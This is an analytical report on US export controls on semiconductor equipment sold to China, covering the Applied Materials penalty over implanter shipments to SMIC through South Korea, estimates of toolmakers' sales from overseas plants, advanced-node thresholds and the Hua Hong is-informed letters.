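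Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to evasion. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) says BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". ArentFox Schiff notes that BIS does not accuse the company of trying to evade the controls, which is closer to the published record. BIS charged the company only with making and attempting prohibited re-exports, and it describes the legal theory as a misunderstanding. The messages show that managers moved the work to keep selling while the licence applications were pending, but not that anyone knew the Korean shipments needed licences too. The Global Trade Group had recognised that controlled American parts could not go to SMIC from any country, so it did not think that simply sending a finished machine through South Korea would work.

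The messages are less clear about whether SMIC could have bought its implanters elsewhere. Applied Materials believed that foreign competitors could quickly make most of what it sold to SMIC. But at a meeting between the two companies' leaders, SMIC urged Applied Materials to ship the implanters as soon as possible, because they were the bottleneck in expanding SMNC, its Beijing subsidiary. If rivals could have delivered equivalent machines immediately, SMIC had little reason to wait until March 2021 and then take 54 of them from Applied Materials. But it may have preferred machines like those its engineers already knew, or it may have been buying from several suppliers.

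The messages that BIS quotes are good evidence that Applied Materials feared losing the business, but weaker evidence that a foreign implanter could have done the same job. They do not name the rivals, and people who want to make a sale tend to stress the competition. Axcelis, the second-largest supplier of implanters, is also American, and the Entity List restricted its American-built machines too.

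### The penalty and the time it took

For each violation, the law allows a civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount would have totaled about $21 million for 56 violations. BIS charged the maximum, twice the value of the transactions, and called the penalty its second-highest ever (BIS, 2026). The largest was the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. AMAT Fined 360 Billion Won for Exporting Semiconductor Equipment to China*.

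The penalty was more than double the value of the completed shipments, so Applied Materials lost money on them. It was about 1 per cent of the company's 2022 revenue, and roughly a quarter of what it expected to lose each year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. A maximum penalty tied to the value of the illegal shipments is a weaker deterrent when a seller makes them to protect much larger sales to the same customer.

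BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it. If it took effect, the denial would be far more damaging than the penalty, because it would bar Applied Materials from taking part in exports of anything subject to the EAR, and the company earned about 90 per cent of its revenue overseas at the time of the shipments. However, ArentFox Schiff points out that the suspension depends only on the company paying the penalty and completing its audits, not on avoiding further violations.

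Applied Materials must carry out two internal audits of its shipments of chip tools to and within China, one for 2026 and one for 2027. The first report is due in July 2027. BIS said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments to SMIC no longer work for the company.

In its *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Applied Materials attributed the shipments to its "misunderstanding" of how the regulations applied. It also reported that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their own inquiries without taking enforcement action. When Reuters asked, the Justice Department did not immediately respond and the SEC declined to comment, according to *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million* (Novruz, 2026). The company's report of the closures is probably reliable, because a listed company would run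 a serious legal risk by misreporting them in an SEC filing.

Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts sent their first subpoena in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment, and Applied Materials (2022) disclosed it that October. In November 2023 Reuters reported a criminal investigation and described the route through South Korea, in a story the South China Morning Post ran as *US chip gear maker Applied Materials under criminal probe*. Reuters' sources put the equipment's value at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), more than the $126 million covered by BIS's eventual charges. Prosecutors and BIS issued further subpoenas up to May 2024, according to a company filing quoted by Tom's Hardware.

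BIS announced the penalty on 11 February 2026, almost five years after the first shipment and more than three and a half years after the last completed one. The penalty may deter other toolmakers, but it did not require Applied Materials to recover any of the machines SMIC already had.

### Which overseas production the ruling covers

BIS concluded only that a machine does not become foreign-made when a company begins production in the United States and then assembles and tests it abroad with "little or no" foreign parts shipped from outside the United States. ArentFox Schiff complains that BIS never said how much foreign content would be enough, or whether it matters which parts are foreign. In *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026), Wiggin and Dana raises other cases the ruling does not settle and asks how much a company's motive should count. The table below shows the current legal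 status of several ways of building a tool.

| How the toolmaker builds the machine | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Starts it in the United States and finishes it abroad, with nearly all the parts shipped from the United States | US origin, so subject to the EAR |
| Ships a full kit of parts from the United States and does all the assembly abroad | Unsettled |
| Starts it in the United States and finishes it abroad with key parts from foreign suppliers | Unsettled |
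| Designs it abroad, but builds part of it in the United States | Unsettled |
| Designs it abroad, buys the parts there and builds it there | Outside the ruling; the de minimis and foreign direct product rules decide |

Wiggin and Dana note that when Applied Materials was shipping through South Korea, SMIC's place on the Entity List did not affect the de minimis calculation. It now does for certain tools, because SMIC is a Footnote 5 entity.

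Even the tighter rules would not necessarily stop a company from supplying SMIC from South Korea. The Footnote 5 rule treats the implanters in this case as ordinary tools. If Applied Materials had sourced and built them in South Korea with less than 25 per cent controlled American content, the December 2024 exemption for that country would have let the subsidiary ship them without a US licence. The company's American staff would still have needed licences to support any sale to SMIC's advanced lines.

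## How much equipment American firms sell to China from plants abroad, and the case for controlling it

Applied Materials shipped about $126 million of equipment to SMIC through South Korea. American toolmakers' ordinary sales to China from plants abroad are many times larger but hard to measure. Chinese customs records show where a machine came from but not who made it, and the toolmakers' accounts don't break down their China revenue by where they built the equipment.

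### What the customs records and the accounts show

Recent estimates start from Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain*, which gives these figures for China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2025:

| Source of the imports | Value in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2 billion | Down more than 34 per cent |
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | Up more than 17 per cent |
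| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | More than doubled |

The American figure was the lowest since 2017. Japan and the Netherlands were still China's main foreign suppliers.

The companies' accounts give a much larger figure. Nikkei Asia put the combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA at nearly $19 billion in fiscal 2025, with China accounting for more than 30 per cent of each company's sales. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* puts its China revenue at $8.5 billion. Lam's total revenue that year was $18.4 billion, according to Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026), so its China revenue was at least $5.5 billion. That leaves at most about $5 billion for KLA.

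The $2 billion of direct American shipments and the $19 billion cover different periods and different goods, so the $17 billion difference is not the value of the tools that the three companies shipped to China from abroad.

### Errors in the comparison

The customs figures cover calendar 2025, but Applied Materials' fiscal year ended on 26 October 2025 and Lam's and KLA's ended in June, so about half of what Lam and KLA reported belongs to 2024. For Lam, replacing the last quarter of 2024 with the last quarter of 2025, as a calendar-year count would, adds about half a billion dollars in revenue from China. Lim (2025), in *The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington's chip war*, reported that Lam earned $1.4 billion from China in the earlier quarter. In the later one, China provided 35 per cent of revenue, according to Lam Research. Quartr's totals imply that Lam's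 revenue was then about $5.3 billion a quarter, so about $1.9 billion came from China.

Revenue also includes sales other than new tools. Applied Materials counts as Chinese revenue the products it ships to fabs in China and the services it performs there. Its services segment, which sells maintenance, spare parts and factory software, brought in 23 per cent of its worldwide revenue, although until October 2025 the segment also sold some tools for older, smaller wafers. The share may be lower in China, where American engineers need a licence to service advanced fabs. Lam Research also sells spare parts, upgrades and refurbished machines, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025).

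Some of Applied Materials' revenue comes from equipment for making display screens, not chips. *AMAT Q4 2025 Earnings Call* puts China's share of the company's systems and services revenue at 28 per cent, while its annual report puts China's share of all revenue at 30 per cent. If "systems and services" means the two chip segments, these figures imply that about $0.9 billion of its China revenue came from elsewhere in the company, probably from display equipment.

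The customs figures are inexact too. The $9.1 billion that China imported from Singapore and Malaysia includes machines from companies that are not American, such as ASM, a Dutch deposition specialist that builds tools in Singapore. It also leaves out what American firms ship from other countries, such as Taiwan and Israel, where Applied Materials has some of its main plants outside the United States. The total could therefore be more or less than what American companies shipped from all their foreign plants.

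The choice of customs codes affects KLA in particular. The international tariff schedule classes optical wafer-inspection instruments as measuring instruments, so a count that covers only the heading for chipmaking machines would leave out much of what KLA sells, including any it ships directly from the United States.

Nikkei Asia says its figures are based on where shipments originated. On that basis, a machine built in California but shipped from a warehouse in Singapore would count as Singaporean, although it would still be American under the EAR. The figures are therefore better evidence of where tools were shipped from than of where they were built.

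### What survives the errors

The table below shows how much services, spare parts and display equipment could change the estimate. It attributes all the tools China imported from the United States to the three companies, which overstates their direct shipments because other American firms, such as Axcelis, also sell to China.

| Share of the $19 billion that was not chip tools | Value of chip tools | Shipped from the United States, at most | Shipped from elsewhere, at least |
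|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19 billion | $2 billion | $17 billion (89 per cent) |
| One third | $12.7 billion | $2 billion | $10.7 billion (84 per cent) |
| Half | $9.5 billion | $2 billion | $7.5 billion (79 per cent) |

Even if half of the $19 billion in revenue came from something other than new tools, about four-fifths of the tools would have reached China from outside the United States. Direct shipments from the United States would make up half of tool sales only if tools accounted for $4 billion of that revenue, which is implausible for companies that mainly sell machines.

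The conclusion also holds without KLA, whose direct shipments may be missing from the customs count. Applied Materials and Lam together earned at least $14 billion. If half of that came from tools, direct shipments could account for at most $2 billion of the $7 billion. Differences in fiscal years could move these figures by a billion dollars or two, but not enough to reverse the result.

Most of the tools American companies sold to China in 2025 therefore probably came from outside the United States. The evidence doesn't support an exact dollar value, or the claim that American firms sold $9.1 billion of tools from Singapore and Malaysia.

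These figures don't show how much equipment went to advanced fabs. Both the customs data and the accounts combine sales of equipment for 7 nm lines with sales of equipment for making washing-machine chips. They also include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, because Applied Materials assigns revenue by the location of the customer's plant.

### Why American toolmakers build abroad

Applied Materials makes its products mainly in the United States, Singapore, Taiwan and Israel, and does some assembly, integration and testing in Japan, China, South Korea and other countries. Its annual report does not list products by plant, so readers cannot tell from it which tools come only from American factories. The company opened a $450 million plant in Singapore in early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and has committed to doubling its manufacturing and research staff there.

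Lam, which makes etching, deposition and cleaning tools, has its largest factory at Batu Kawan in the Malaysian state of Penang. The site covers 800,000 square feet. KLA finished the first phase of a $200 million expansion in Singapore in October 2024, and a second phase will bring the site to 420,000 square feet and add about 400 jobs.

These companies have good commercial reasons to manufacture in Asia. Applied Materials says that moving manufacturing and supply work there brings it closer to customers and lowers its costs. In fiscal 2025, 86 per cent of its revenue came from the Asia-Pacific region, and 56 per cent came from the region excluding China. It also pays reduced tax rates in Singapore under conditional agreements that begin to expire in fiscal 2030. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Lam was building in Malaysia because demand had outgrown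 its American plants. Lam's revenue growth supports his explanation, with a rise of about 26 per cent in fiscal 2026, to $23.2 billion.

Tariffs give companies another reason to ship from outside the United States, even when no export controls apply. China put new tariffs on American goods in 2025, and Applied Materials warns that tariffs raise what its customers pay to import its products. A Chinese fab could avoid a tariff on American goods by buying the same tool from Malaysia.

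Controls may still have influenced where companies expanded. Applied Materials enlarged its South Korean operation to keep supplying SMIC after the United States required a licence for implanters. Nikkei Asia first reported the wider move of production to Southeast Asia in early 2023, a few months after the October 2022 controls. But large factories take years to plan, and these companies were also expanding to serve customers in Taiwan and South Korea, so a plant's location is weak evidence of why a company built it.

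### Three kinds of sale that people call evasion

People use "evasion" and "loophole" for sales with quite different legal positions. The table separates them.

| Kind of sale | Example | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A toolmaker breaks the existing rule | Applied Materials sent implanters to SMIC through South Korea without the licences it needed | Investigation and penalties |
| An American company's foreign plant makes a sale that the rule allows | A Malaysian subsidiary sells an ordinary etching tool, outside the EAR, to an unlisted fab that makes only older chips | A wider rule |
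| A foreign-owned rival makes the sale | A Japanese company sells an etching tool from Japan to a fab that an American company may not supply | A Japanese control, or a US rule that no longer exempts Japan |

Customs records do not distinguish between these sales, because they list each one only as a machine from South Korea, Malaysia or Japan. The growth of imports from Southeast Asia is therefore not evidence of growing violations. The violations that BIS charged in the Applied Materials case covered about 20 months and were worth less than 1 per cent of what the three American companies earned from China in fiscal 2025 alone. Other violations may have gone undetected, but the customs figures contain no evidence of them.

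A lawful sale can still defeat the purpose of an export control. McGuire writes that the overseas subsidiaries whose sales led to the December 2024 rules were exploiting a critical loophole. The rules at the time permitted those sales, so a penalty would not have been the right response.

### The case for covering subsidiaries

In 2026, the Commerce Department sent letters restricting toolmakers' shipments to Hua Hong. McGuire welcomed the move in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, but said that "to have any effect, it must capture all shipments from US toolmakers", including those from overseas subsidiaries.

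A Lam etching tool built in Penang does the same job as one built in California. If export controls cover only tools built in California, Lam can fill a Chinese fab's order from Penang, and the main effect of the controls is to move work from one factory to the other.

The customs and revenue figures support him on the size of the gap. If direct shipments are only a tenth to a fifth of the tools that American companies sell to China, controlling only those shipments would leave most of the trade untouched. Companies could also move some of their remaining American production abroad over time.

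McGuire's "any effect" is too strong, because a control on American shipments would matter where a company makes a tool only in the United States and cannot quickly move production. Applied Materials needed about six months to expand its South Korean site, which still depended on parts from Massachusetts. Such a delay can hold up a new production line, especially if the missing tool is a bottleneck.

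His statement also does not show how much of the gap BIS had already closed. By April 2026 the Footnote 5 rule covered many subsidiaries' sales, including some to unmarked fabs that the seller had reason to know were making advanced chips. A toolmaker that had received a BIS letter about a particular fab would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect advanced production there. The letters could have brought subsidiaries' sales under the existing rule even without mentioning subsidiaries, though this depends on their wording and on how BIS applies the rule.

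McGuire's evidence that controls on foreign-built tools matter includes a House select committee finding that five Chinese fabs now under comprehensive US controls, including SMIC Beijing and YMTC, were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024. This is more useful than the customs data because it identifies the buyers. But it counts sales from all locations, and some of the five were added to the Entity List only in December 2024, so much of the trade may have been unrestricted when it took place.

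The committee also found that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rule, which McGuire takes as a sign that the rule worked. This is more direct evidence, although three months is a short period to judge by because fabs order these machines well in advance.

The companies' total China revenue is a poor substitute for data on sales from their plants abroad. Lim reported that Applied Materials' China revenue fell by 25 per cent in the quarter around the turn of the year, while Lam's fell by 10 per cent in the last three months of 2024. Toolmakers had until the end of December to comply with the new rule, so it can explain little of Lam's decline. Chinese fabs had also been stockpiling equipment in case controls tightened, which made the previous year's sales unusually high.

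### Would foreign rivals take the sales?

The main objection to the control's effectiveness is that a Chinese fab denied a tool from Lam's Malaysian plant may buy one from Tokyo Electron instead, in which case American companies would lose the income while the fab kept operating. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that controls could be "lose-lose" unless allies matched them. He was speaking partly about components, where European and Japanese suppliers can fill some of the gaps left by American ones. McGuire agrees that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers have gained sales at restricted fabs, but he concludes that the United States should extend its controls to them.

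This weakens a control on subsidiaries most for ordinary etching and deposition machines, which Tokyo Electron also makes, and less for inspection and measurement tools. David Chuang, an analyst at Isaiah Research, told Lim in early 2025 that China had no domestic alternative to KLA's products and that Chinese fabs would do anything to get measurement tools. Controlling sales from KLA's Singapore plant could therefore restrict supply even if the same rule for etching tools mainly moved sales to Japanese firms.

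Officials cannot rely on the companies to tell them which tools Chinese fabs can replace. Applied Materials tells investors that it may lose sales to foreign and Chinese rivals if it cannot get licences. It has a legal reason to disclose that risk and a commercial reason to stress it, and its warning does not identify which tools have good alternatives.

### Could companies move their design work too?

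If the United States controls foreign-built tools because of their American technology, toolmakers have a reason to do more of their engineering elsewhere. Applied Materials already develops its products mainly in the United States, India and Israel. Of its 36,500 employees, 46 per cent are in Asia-Pacific and 42 per cent in North America.

An American toolmaker would not escape the current rules just by moving its designers abroad. The rules also depend on the chips inside a tool and, for plants in countries such as Malaysia, on the nationality of the seller's ultimate parent. The company would also have to change its corporate nationality, which is a much bigger step.

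Moving final assembly to an exempt country would be easier. The rule treats an American company's plant in Japan more leniently than its plant in Malaysia, and Applied Materials already does some manufacturing in Japan. A control that exempts subsidiaries in some countries could therefore shift production there without reducing the supply of equipment to China. McGuire's proposal to suspend the exemptions until allies match the American controls would remove the incentive to move, but it would cause more friction with allies.

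Moving engineering abroad could still weaken American control in the long run. BIS's authority over foreign tools depends on chip plants using American technology, and the restrictions on US persons matter because toolmakers rely on American specialists. Both controls would be less effective if companies developed new generations of tools abroad.

### Host governments and research budgets

A country that hosts an American-owned plant may object to Washington deciding what the plant can export. The loudest objections so far have come from Europe, in response to the MATCH Act. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reported that the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wanted allies to agree controls through consultation, and that the Dutch government called the bill unacceptable long-arm jurisdiction. Those complaints concern European companies such as ASML. Washington has a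 stronger claim over subsidiaries of American companies, but Singapore and Malaysia also have jobs and investment at stake. Both could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, but they would then be applying American policy to one of their largest trading partners.

Toolmakers also argue that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps them ahead. Applied Materials spent $3.57 billion on research, development and engineering in fiscal 2025, or 12.6 per cent of its revenue. If that ratio stayed the same, losing all its China revenue would cut this spending by about $1.1 billion, nearly a third. A control limited to advanced fabs would cut it by much less. The company once feared losing roughly $1 billion in sales a year if SMIC stopped buying from it, which at the same ratio would reduce research spending by about $130 million.

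So far, research spending has not fallen with Chinese revenue. Applied Materials' China revenue fell by $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, but its research spending rose by $337 million because sales to Taiwan and South Korea grew by nearly $4 billion. Lam's total revenue also grew, by 15 per cent, as China's share of it fell from 34 per cent in the quarter to March 2026 to 26 per cent in the quarter to June (Lam Research, 2026).

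Demand for AI chips has made up for the losses, but may not do so indefinitely. Lim quotes analysts who doubt that any other market could replace China's, because China has so many fabs and buys so many of the chips they make. The research argument is therefore stronger against a country-wide ban during a weak market than against controlling the subsidiaries' sales to advanced fabs during the present boom.

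## Identifying which factories make advanced chips

The case for controlling subsidiaries' sales is strongest when the control covers only factories that make advanced chips, and such a control works only if sellers and officials can identify those factories. The law distinguishes advanced chips from ordinary ones fairly precisely. Applying that distinction to a factory is harder, because toolmakers ship the machines months or years before the factory makes a chip that an outsider could examine.

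### The thresholds

Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, as the text stood on 11 August 2026, a chip is an advanced-node chip if it meets any one of the tests for its type:

- **Logic:** the chip has non-planar transistors, or its production node is 16/14 nm or smaller.
- **NAND:** the chip has 128 or more layers of memory cells.
- **DRAM:** the memory cell covers less than 0.0026 square micrometres, the chip stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or a single die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect stacked chips.

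Logic chips have two tests, one for transistor structure and one for node, because a node's name is only a rough guide to the technology. A planar transistor lies flat on the silicon, while a non-planar one has a raised channel, often shaped like a fin, which gives better control over the current. Intel put fins on its 22 nm chips more than a decade ago. A Chinese fab that did the same today would count as advanced, although 22 nm is above the node limit. To determine the node, BIS refers exporters to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by renaming its process.

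BIS revised the DRAM tests in December 2024, partly to cover chips that gain capacity through stacking, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. High-bandwidth memory gains its capacity this way. Density is capacity divided by area, and a stack's area is its footprint. A 16-gigabit chip covering 100 square millimetres has a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, which is below the threshold. A stack of four holds 64 gigabits on the same footprint, a density of 0.64, so it counts as advanced.

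BIS amended the EAR again on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes that rule as a set of controls on AI chips and data centres, so the thresholds probably did not change, but exporters should check the current text.

### What counts as a facility

The EAR apply these thresholds to a "facility" where advanced-node chips are produced. According to BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), each building is a separate facility. If one building contains a 14 nm line and a 28 nm line, the control covers the whole building. If the lines are in neighbouring buildings on one campus, only the 14 nm building is restricted, and the seller must take enough care to ensure that its tool goes to the 28 nm building.

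A chipmaker can therefore protect its older lines from the controls by putting its advanced line in a separate building. BIS's answers do not cover wafers that leave the advanced building for a few processing steps in a neighboring one.

Which items need a licence depends on what the seller knows. Under section 744.23, set out in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), a seller that knows a Chinese facility produces advanced-node chips needs a licence for anything subject to the EAR that the facility will use to develop or make chips, including ordinary parts that BIS does not otherwise control. A seller that is unsure needs a licence only for chip tools, materials, software and technology on the control list. BIS generally reviews applications for Chinese-owned facilities with a presumption of denial,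 so a seller that cannot find out what a facility makes will often lose the sale.

Section 744.23 defines an advanced facility by its production, but the EAR class prototypes and pilot lines as development, which comes before production. Read literally, the section does not make a building an advanced facility while its owner is still developing a 7 nm process there, even though the owner has to buy many of the tools at this stage. Lawyers could dispute when trial wafers become production.

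BIS can close the gap case by case by notifying a company that it needs a licence to sell to a particular buyer because of an unacceptable risk that the buyer will use the item for advanced chips. BIS doesn't have to show that the buyer already makes such chips.

### Why an advanced line is easy to miss

A 28 nm line and a 7 nm line that relies on DUV scanners use many of the same kinds of deposition tools, etchers, implanters and cleaning machines. Both also need immersion scanners for their finest layers. The 7 nm line uses all this equipment more heavily because of multi-patterning. Some specialised tools would identify a line as advanced, but US rules already bar many of them from all of China.

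A factory can make 7 nm chips with a small share of its capacity. As a rough example, suppose a factory can make 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, and a 7 nm wafer takes three times as much machine time. Making 3,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would take as much machine time as 9,000 wafers at 28 nm, less than a quarter of its capacity. The factory could still make 31,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, so most of its customers would know it as a 28 nm fab.

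Those 3,000 wafers would still matter, because they could produce about 72,000 large working chips a month. This assumes that each wafer holds about 60 chips of the largest size a scanner can expose, and that 40 per cent of them work, the yield industry insiders told the Hindustan Times to expect when a fab makes advanced chips with older lithography tools. A new line would probably have a lower yield at first.

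Fabs also change what they make. An etching tool shipped to a 28 nm line this year may be used for a more advanced process next year, and the toolmaker may find out only if its engineers service the machine.

### What outsiders can observe

BIS expects US persons to consider public information, the item's capability, commercial market data and the buyer's statement about how it will use the item, though each kind of evidence has weaknesses. US persons can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a particular fab.

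**Tool orders.** Toolmakers have the best view of a fab before it opens, because they configure the machines and send engineers to install them. An unusually large number of etching and deposition tools for each scanner suggests multi-patterning, but it can also mean that the customer makes NAND, which needs a lot of etching too. Chinese fabs have also been stockpiling tools, so an order may be much larger than the buyer's stated production line needs. Each toolmaker sees only its own sales, so an etcher supplier does not normally know how many scanners the customer bought from ASML. Officials with information from several suppliers could combine the orders.

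Satellite images and planning documents can show a fab's size and when construction started, but a cleanroom for 28 nm chips looks much like one for 7 nm from outside. A finished building may not contain a working production line. SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, built a cleanroom at its Dalian plant in 2023 and was still seeking permission to install tools there in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

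**Websites and filings.** A contract chipmaker's website advertises what outside customers can order, so it may leave out a process that is still in development or reserved for one buyer. Filings can also be vague. In December 2025 Hua Hong Semiconductor announced that it would buy a controlling stake in its affiliate Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) for technological upgrades and research, which could mean developing a 7 nm process or improving a 28 nm one.

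Engineers can buy a phone or a server, cut open its processor and measure the transistors. TechInsights used this kind of teardown in 2023 to show that SMIC had made a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone. Teardowns are the most reliable evidence of what a company can make, but they are possible only after the chips are on sale, and they do not show which factory made them.

A fab that advertises for engineers with experience of fin-shaped transistors probably wants to make those transistors, though it may want the engineers only for research. A fab can also recruit quietly through former colleagues, so a lack of job advertisements doesn't rule out production.

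The Hua Hong case became public through people who knew about the work. Insiders can name a building and a date, details that can rarely be learned from other evidence, but outsiders can't easily check their claims or learn their motives.

### The Hua Hong letters

Huali, the contract chipmaking business of the Hua Hong group, began research on 7 nm chips at its Fab 6 in Shanghai in 2025, according to a March 2026 Reuters report based on four people familiar with the project (carried by Hindustan Times as *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip*). Huawei was collaborating with Hua Hong on the process. Another source told Reuters that SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed Chinese toolmaker, supported the research and had tested its equipment at a site in Shenzhen. Biren, a Chinese AI processor designer on the Entity List, was using the line for a tapeout, the step in which a chip design becomes a physical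 prototype.

Huali planned to be able to make a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Reuters could not establish how Hua Hong had reached 7 nm or how efficient the process was. It said nobody had reported the project before, although McGuire had mentioned Huali's 7 nm work in his testimony the previous November.

According to the group's website, its most advanced fab, Fab 6, made 28 nm and 22 nm chips. A seller that relied on the website would have classed Fab 6 as an ordinary plant.

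Reuters reported on 28 April, in a story carried by Newsmax, that the Commerce Department had sent is-informed letters to at least a handful of suppliers in the second half of the month. Its sources believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. The letters restricted the supply of tools and other materials to Fab 6 and Fab 8a, two sites that American officials thought might make China's most sophisticated chips. Fab 8a did not appear on Huali's website, and Reuters' sources believed it was still under construction.

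Reuters described the letters as orders to halt shipments. An is-informed letter normally imposes a licence requirement, but when BIS presumes it will refuse the licence, the effect is much the same as a halt.

For American-built tools, the letters probably changed more at Fab 6 than at Fab 8a. Sellers already needed a licence to send these tools to Fab 8a, even if they knew nothing about the fab, because section 744.23 covers fabs whose node is unknown. At Fab 6, a seller could have pointed to the website and to years of 28 nm production as evidence that the fab did not make advanced chips. The Reuters report in March had already weakened that defence, and the letters removed it. They also restricted supplies to the building's older lines, because BIS treats a whole building as restricted if any line in it is.

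The letters were well timed for Fab 8a, because denying tools to an empty building stops production before it starts, but Fab 6 already had the equipment for its research. The letters still came about a year after the 7 nm work began, and roughly eight months before Huali hoped to produce wafers in volume. They followed the Reuters report by a few weeks, but this does not show that the report prompted them. Officials may have known about Fab 6 for much longer and waited for other reasons, such as the trade truce with China.

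Applied Materials' shares fell by 5.8 per cent, KLA's by 4.7 per cent and Lam's by 3.1 per cent on the day Reuters reported the letters. One of its sources said that suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or one retooling for finer chips. The falls probably also reflected fear of further controls, so they are a poor measure of what these two fabs were worth to the suppliers.

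The letters are not public. On 29 April, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls, said it was unclear whether other American suppliers had received letters or whether the restrictions covered more Hua Hong sites (*Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers*, 2026). The Commerce Department declined to comment to Reuters, and no official account has since answered these questions.

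It is also not public whether the letters cover tools built abroad, which McGuire said they must do to have any effect. A notice under section 744.23 applies only to items subject to the EAR, so BIS might also have to rely on its foreign direct product rules to control an ordinary etching tool from Lam's Malaysian plant. It is unclear from the public record whether the Hua Hong control covers most of the three companies' sales to these fabs or only the small part that they ship from the United States.

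The letters sent in 2022 to Nvidia, AMD and the three large toolmakers later became rules that also applied to other companies. According to The Standard's copy of the Reuters story, such letters have not always been followed by rules under the Trump administration. Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions in April 2026, according to FDD. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026) reports that the MATCH Act would name Hua Hong as a restricted company. It is unclear from public reports whether Huali has reached its production target or Fab 8a has opened.

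### Naming fabs on the Entity List

Exporters prefer a public list to private letters, and in comments on the 2023 rules they asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to identify the facilities that make advanced-node chips. BIS agreed that this would help companies comply, and presented its December 2024 Entity List additions as a response.

BIS chose some of those 140 additions to hold back advanced chip production and others to hold back Chinese toolmaking, so they are not a list of advanced fabs. It gave only 16 organisations the Footnote 5 designation and did not add CXMT.

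Naming a company on the Entity List makes enforcement easier because BIS does not have to prove what the company's fabs make, as it did not in the Applied Materials case. A listing also binds every seller of items subject to the EAR, while a BIS letter binds only the companies that receive it.

While the affiliates rule is suspended, a chipmaker can create a new legal entity faster than officials can add it to the list. BIS acknowledges in the preamble to its 2024 rule that China has been building extra facilities as alternative suppliers to its fabs. It says it will add companies as it identifies them and warns exporters to keep checking buyers that are not on the list.

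To help with this, BIS added eight warning signs to its guidance in the same rule, including overlapping managers and inherited orders. The signs draw on the knowledge of sellers, who often see suspicious details before officials do. They work less well against a fab that has a genuine 28 nm business and orders ordinary tools in its own name, as Fab 6 could have done.

### Fabs whose owners cooperate

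Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes logic chips there. The United States issues annual licences that let these companies keep their plants running. BIS also reviews applications under section 744.23 with a presumption of approval if the buyer is headquartered in the United States or one of a group of partner countries that includes South Korea and Taiwan, and no Chinese company holds a majority stake.

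Officials can classify these fabs much more easily than Hua Hong's. The owners have large businesses outside China that depend on American goodwill, and they have to explain what each tool is for when they apply for a licence. Because the licences are yearly, officials can also ask regularly what has changed.

Officials and owners can still disagree about which category a tool falls into. The Commerce Department said in August 2025 that it did not plan to license equipment that would expand or upgrade chip plants in China. SK Hynix wants to install tools in the empty cleanroom at its NAND plant in Dalian, and argues that this would add no capacity because it built the room in 2023. Commerce officials have kept to their position but have not formally refused the licence. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported in November 2026 that executives of Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, had met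 the officials nearly ten times since late August.

In return, Solidigm can offer its plan to spend about $45 billion on two NAND fabs in New York. People familiar with the plan said the company needs more output and more advanced chips from Dalian to pay for them. It is negotiating a separate licence for 2027 to cover maintenance. Both sides know what is in the Dalian plant, so the dispute is about policy, whereas officials had to act on a belief about what Fab 8a was for.

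### Factory, company or country

A government can restrict equipment sales to named factories, whole companies or a whole country. Narrower controls depend more on officials correctly identifying which factories make advanced chips.

| Scope | Advanced lines it misses | Ordinary lines it blocks | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named factories, as in the Hua Hong letters | Lines in buildings that officials have not identified | Older lines in the same building | Within months, if the chipmaker opens, retools or moves a line |
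| A whole company, as on the Entity List | Lines at partners and at new companies that are not listed | All the company's older fabs | When the company sets up a new entity, or its customers move to another chipmaker |
| A whole country, by type of tool | Lines that can manage without the tool, or already have it | Every older line that needs the tool | When fabs find a way to do the same job with other tools, which may take years |

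The Hua Hong letters show how a factory list can miss advanced production. They named two sites, so a 7 nm line in one of the group's other fabs would need another letter, and officials would first have to learn about the line. A public warning about Huali came about five months before the letters. A chipmaker that knew officials were restricting sites one at a time could also spread its advanced work across several of them.

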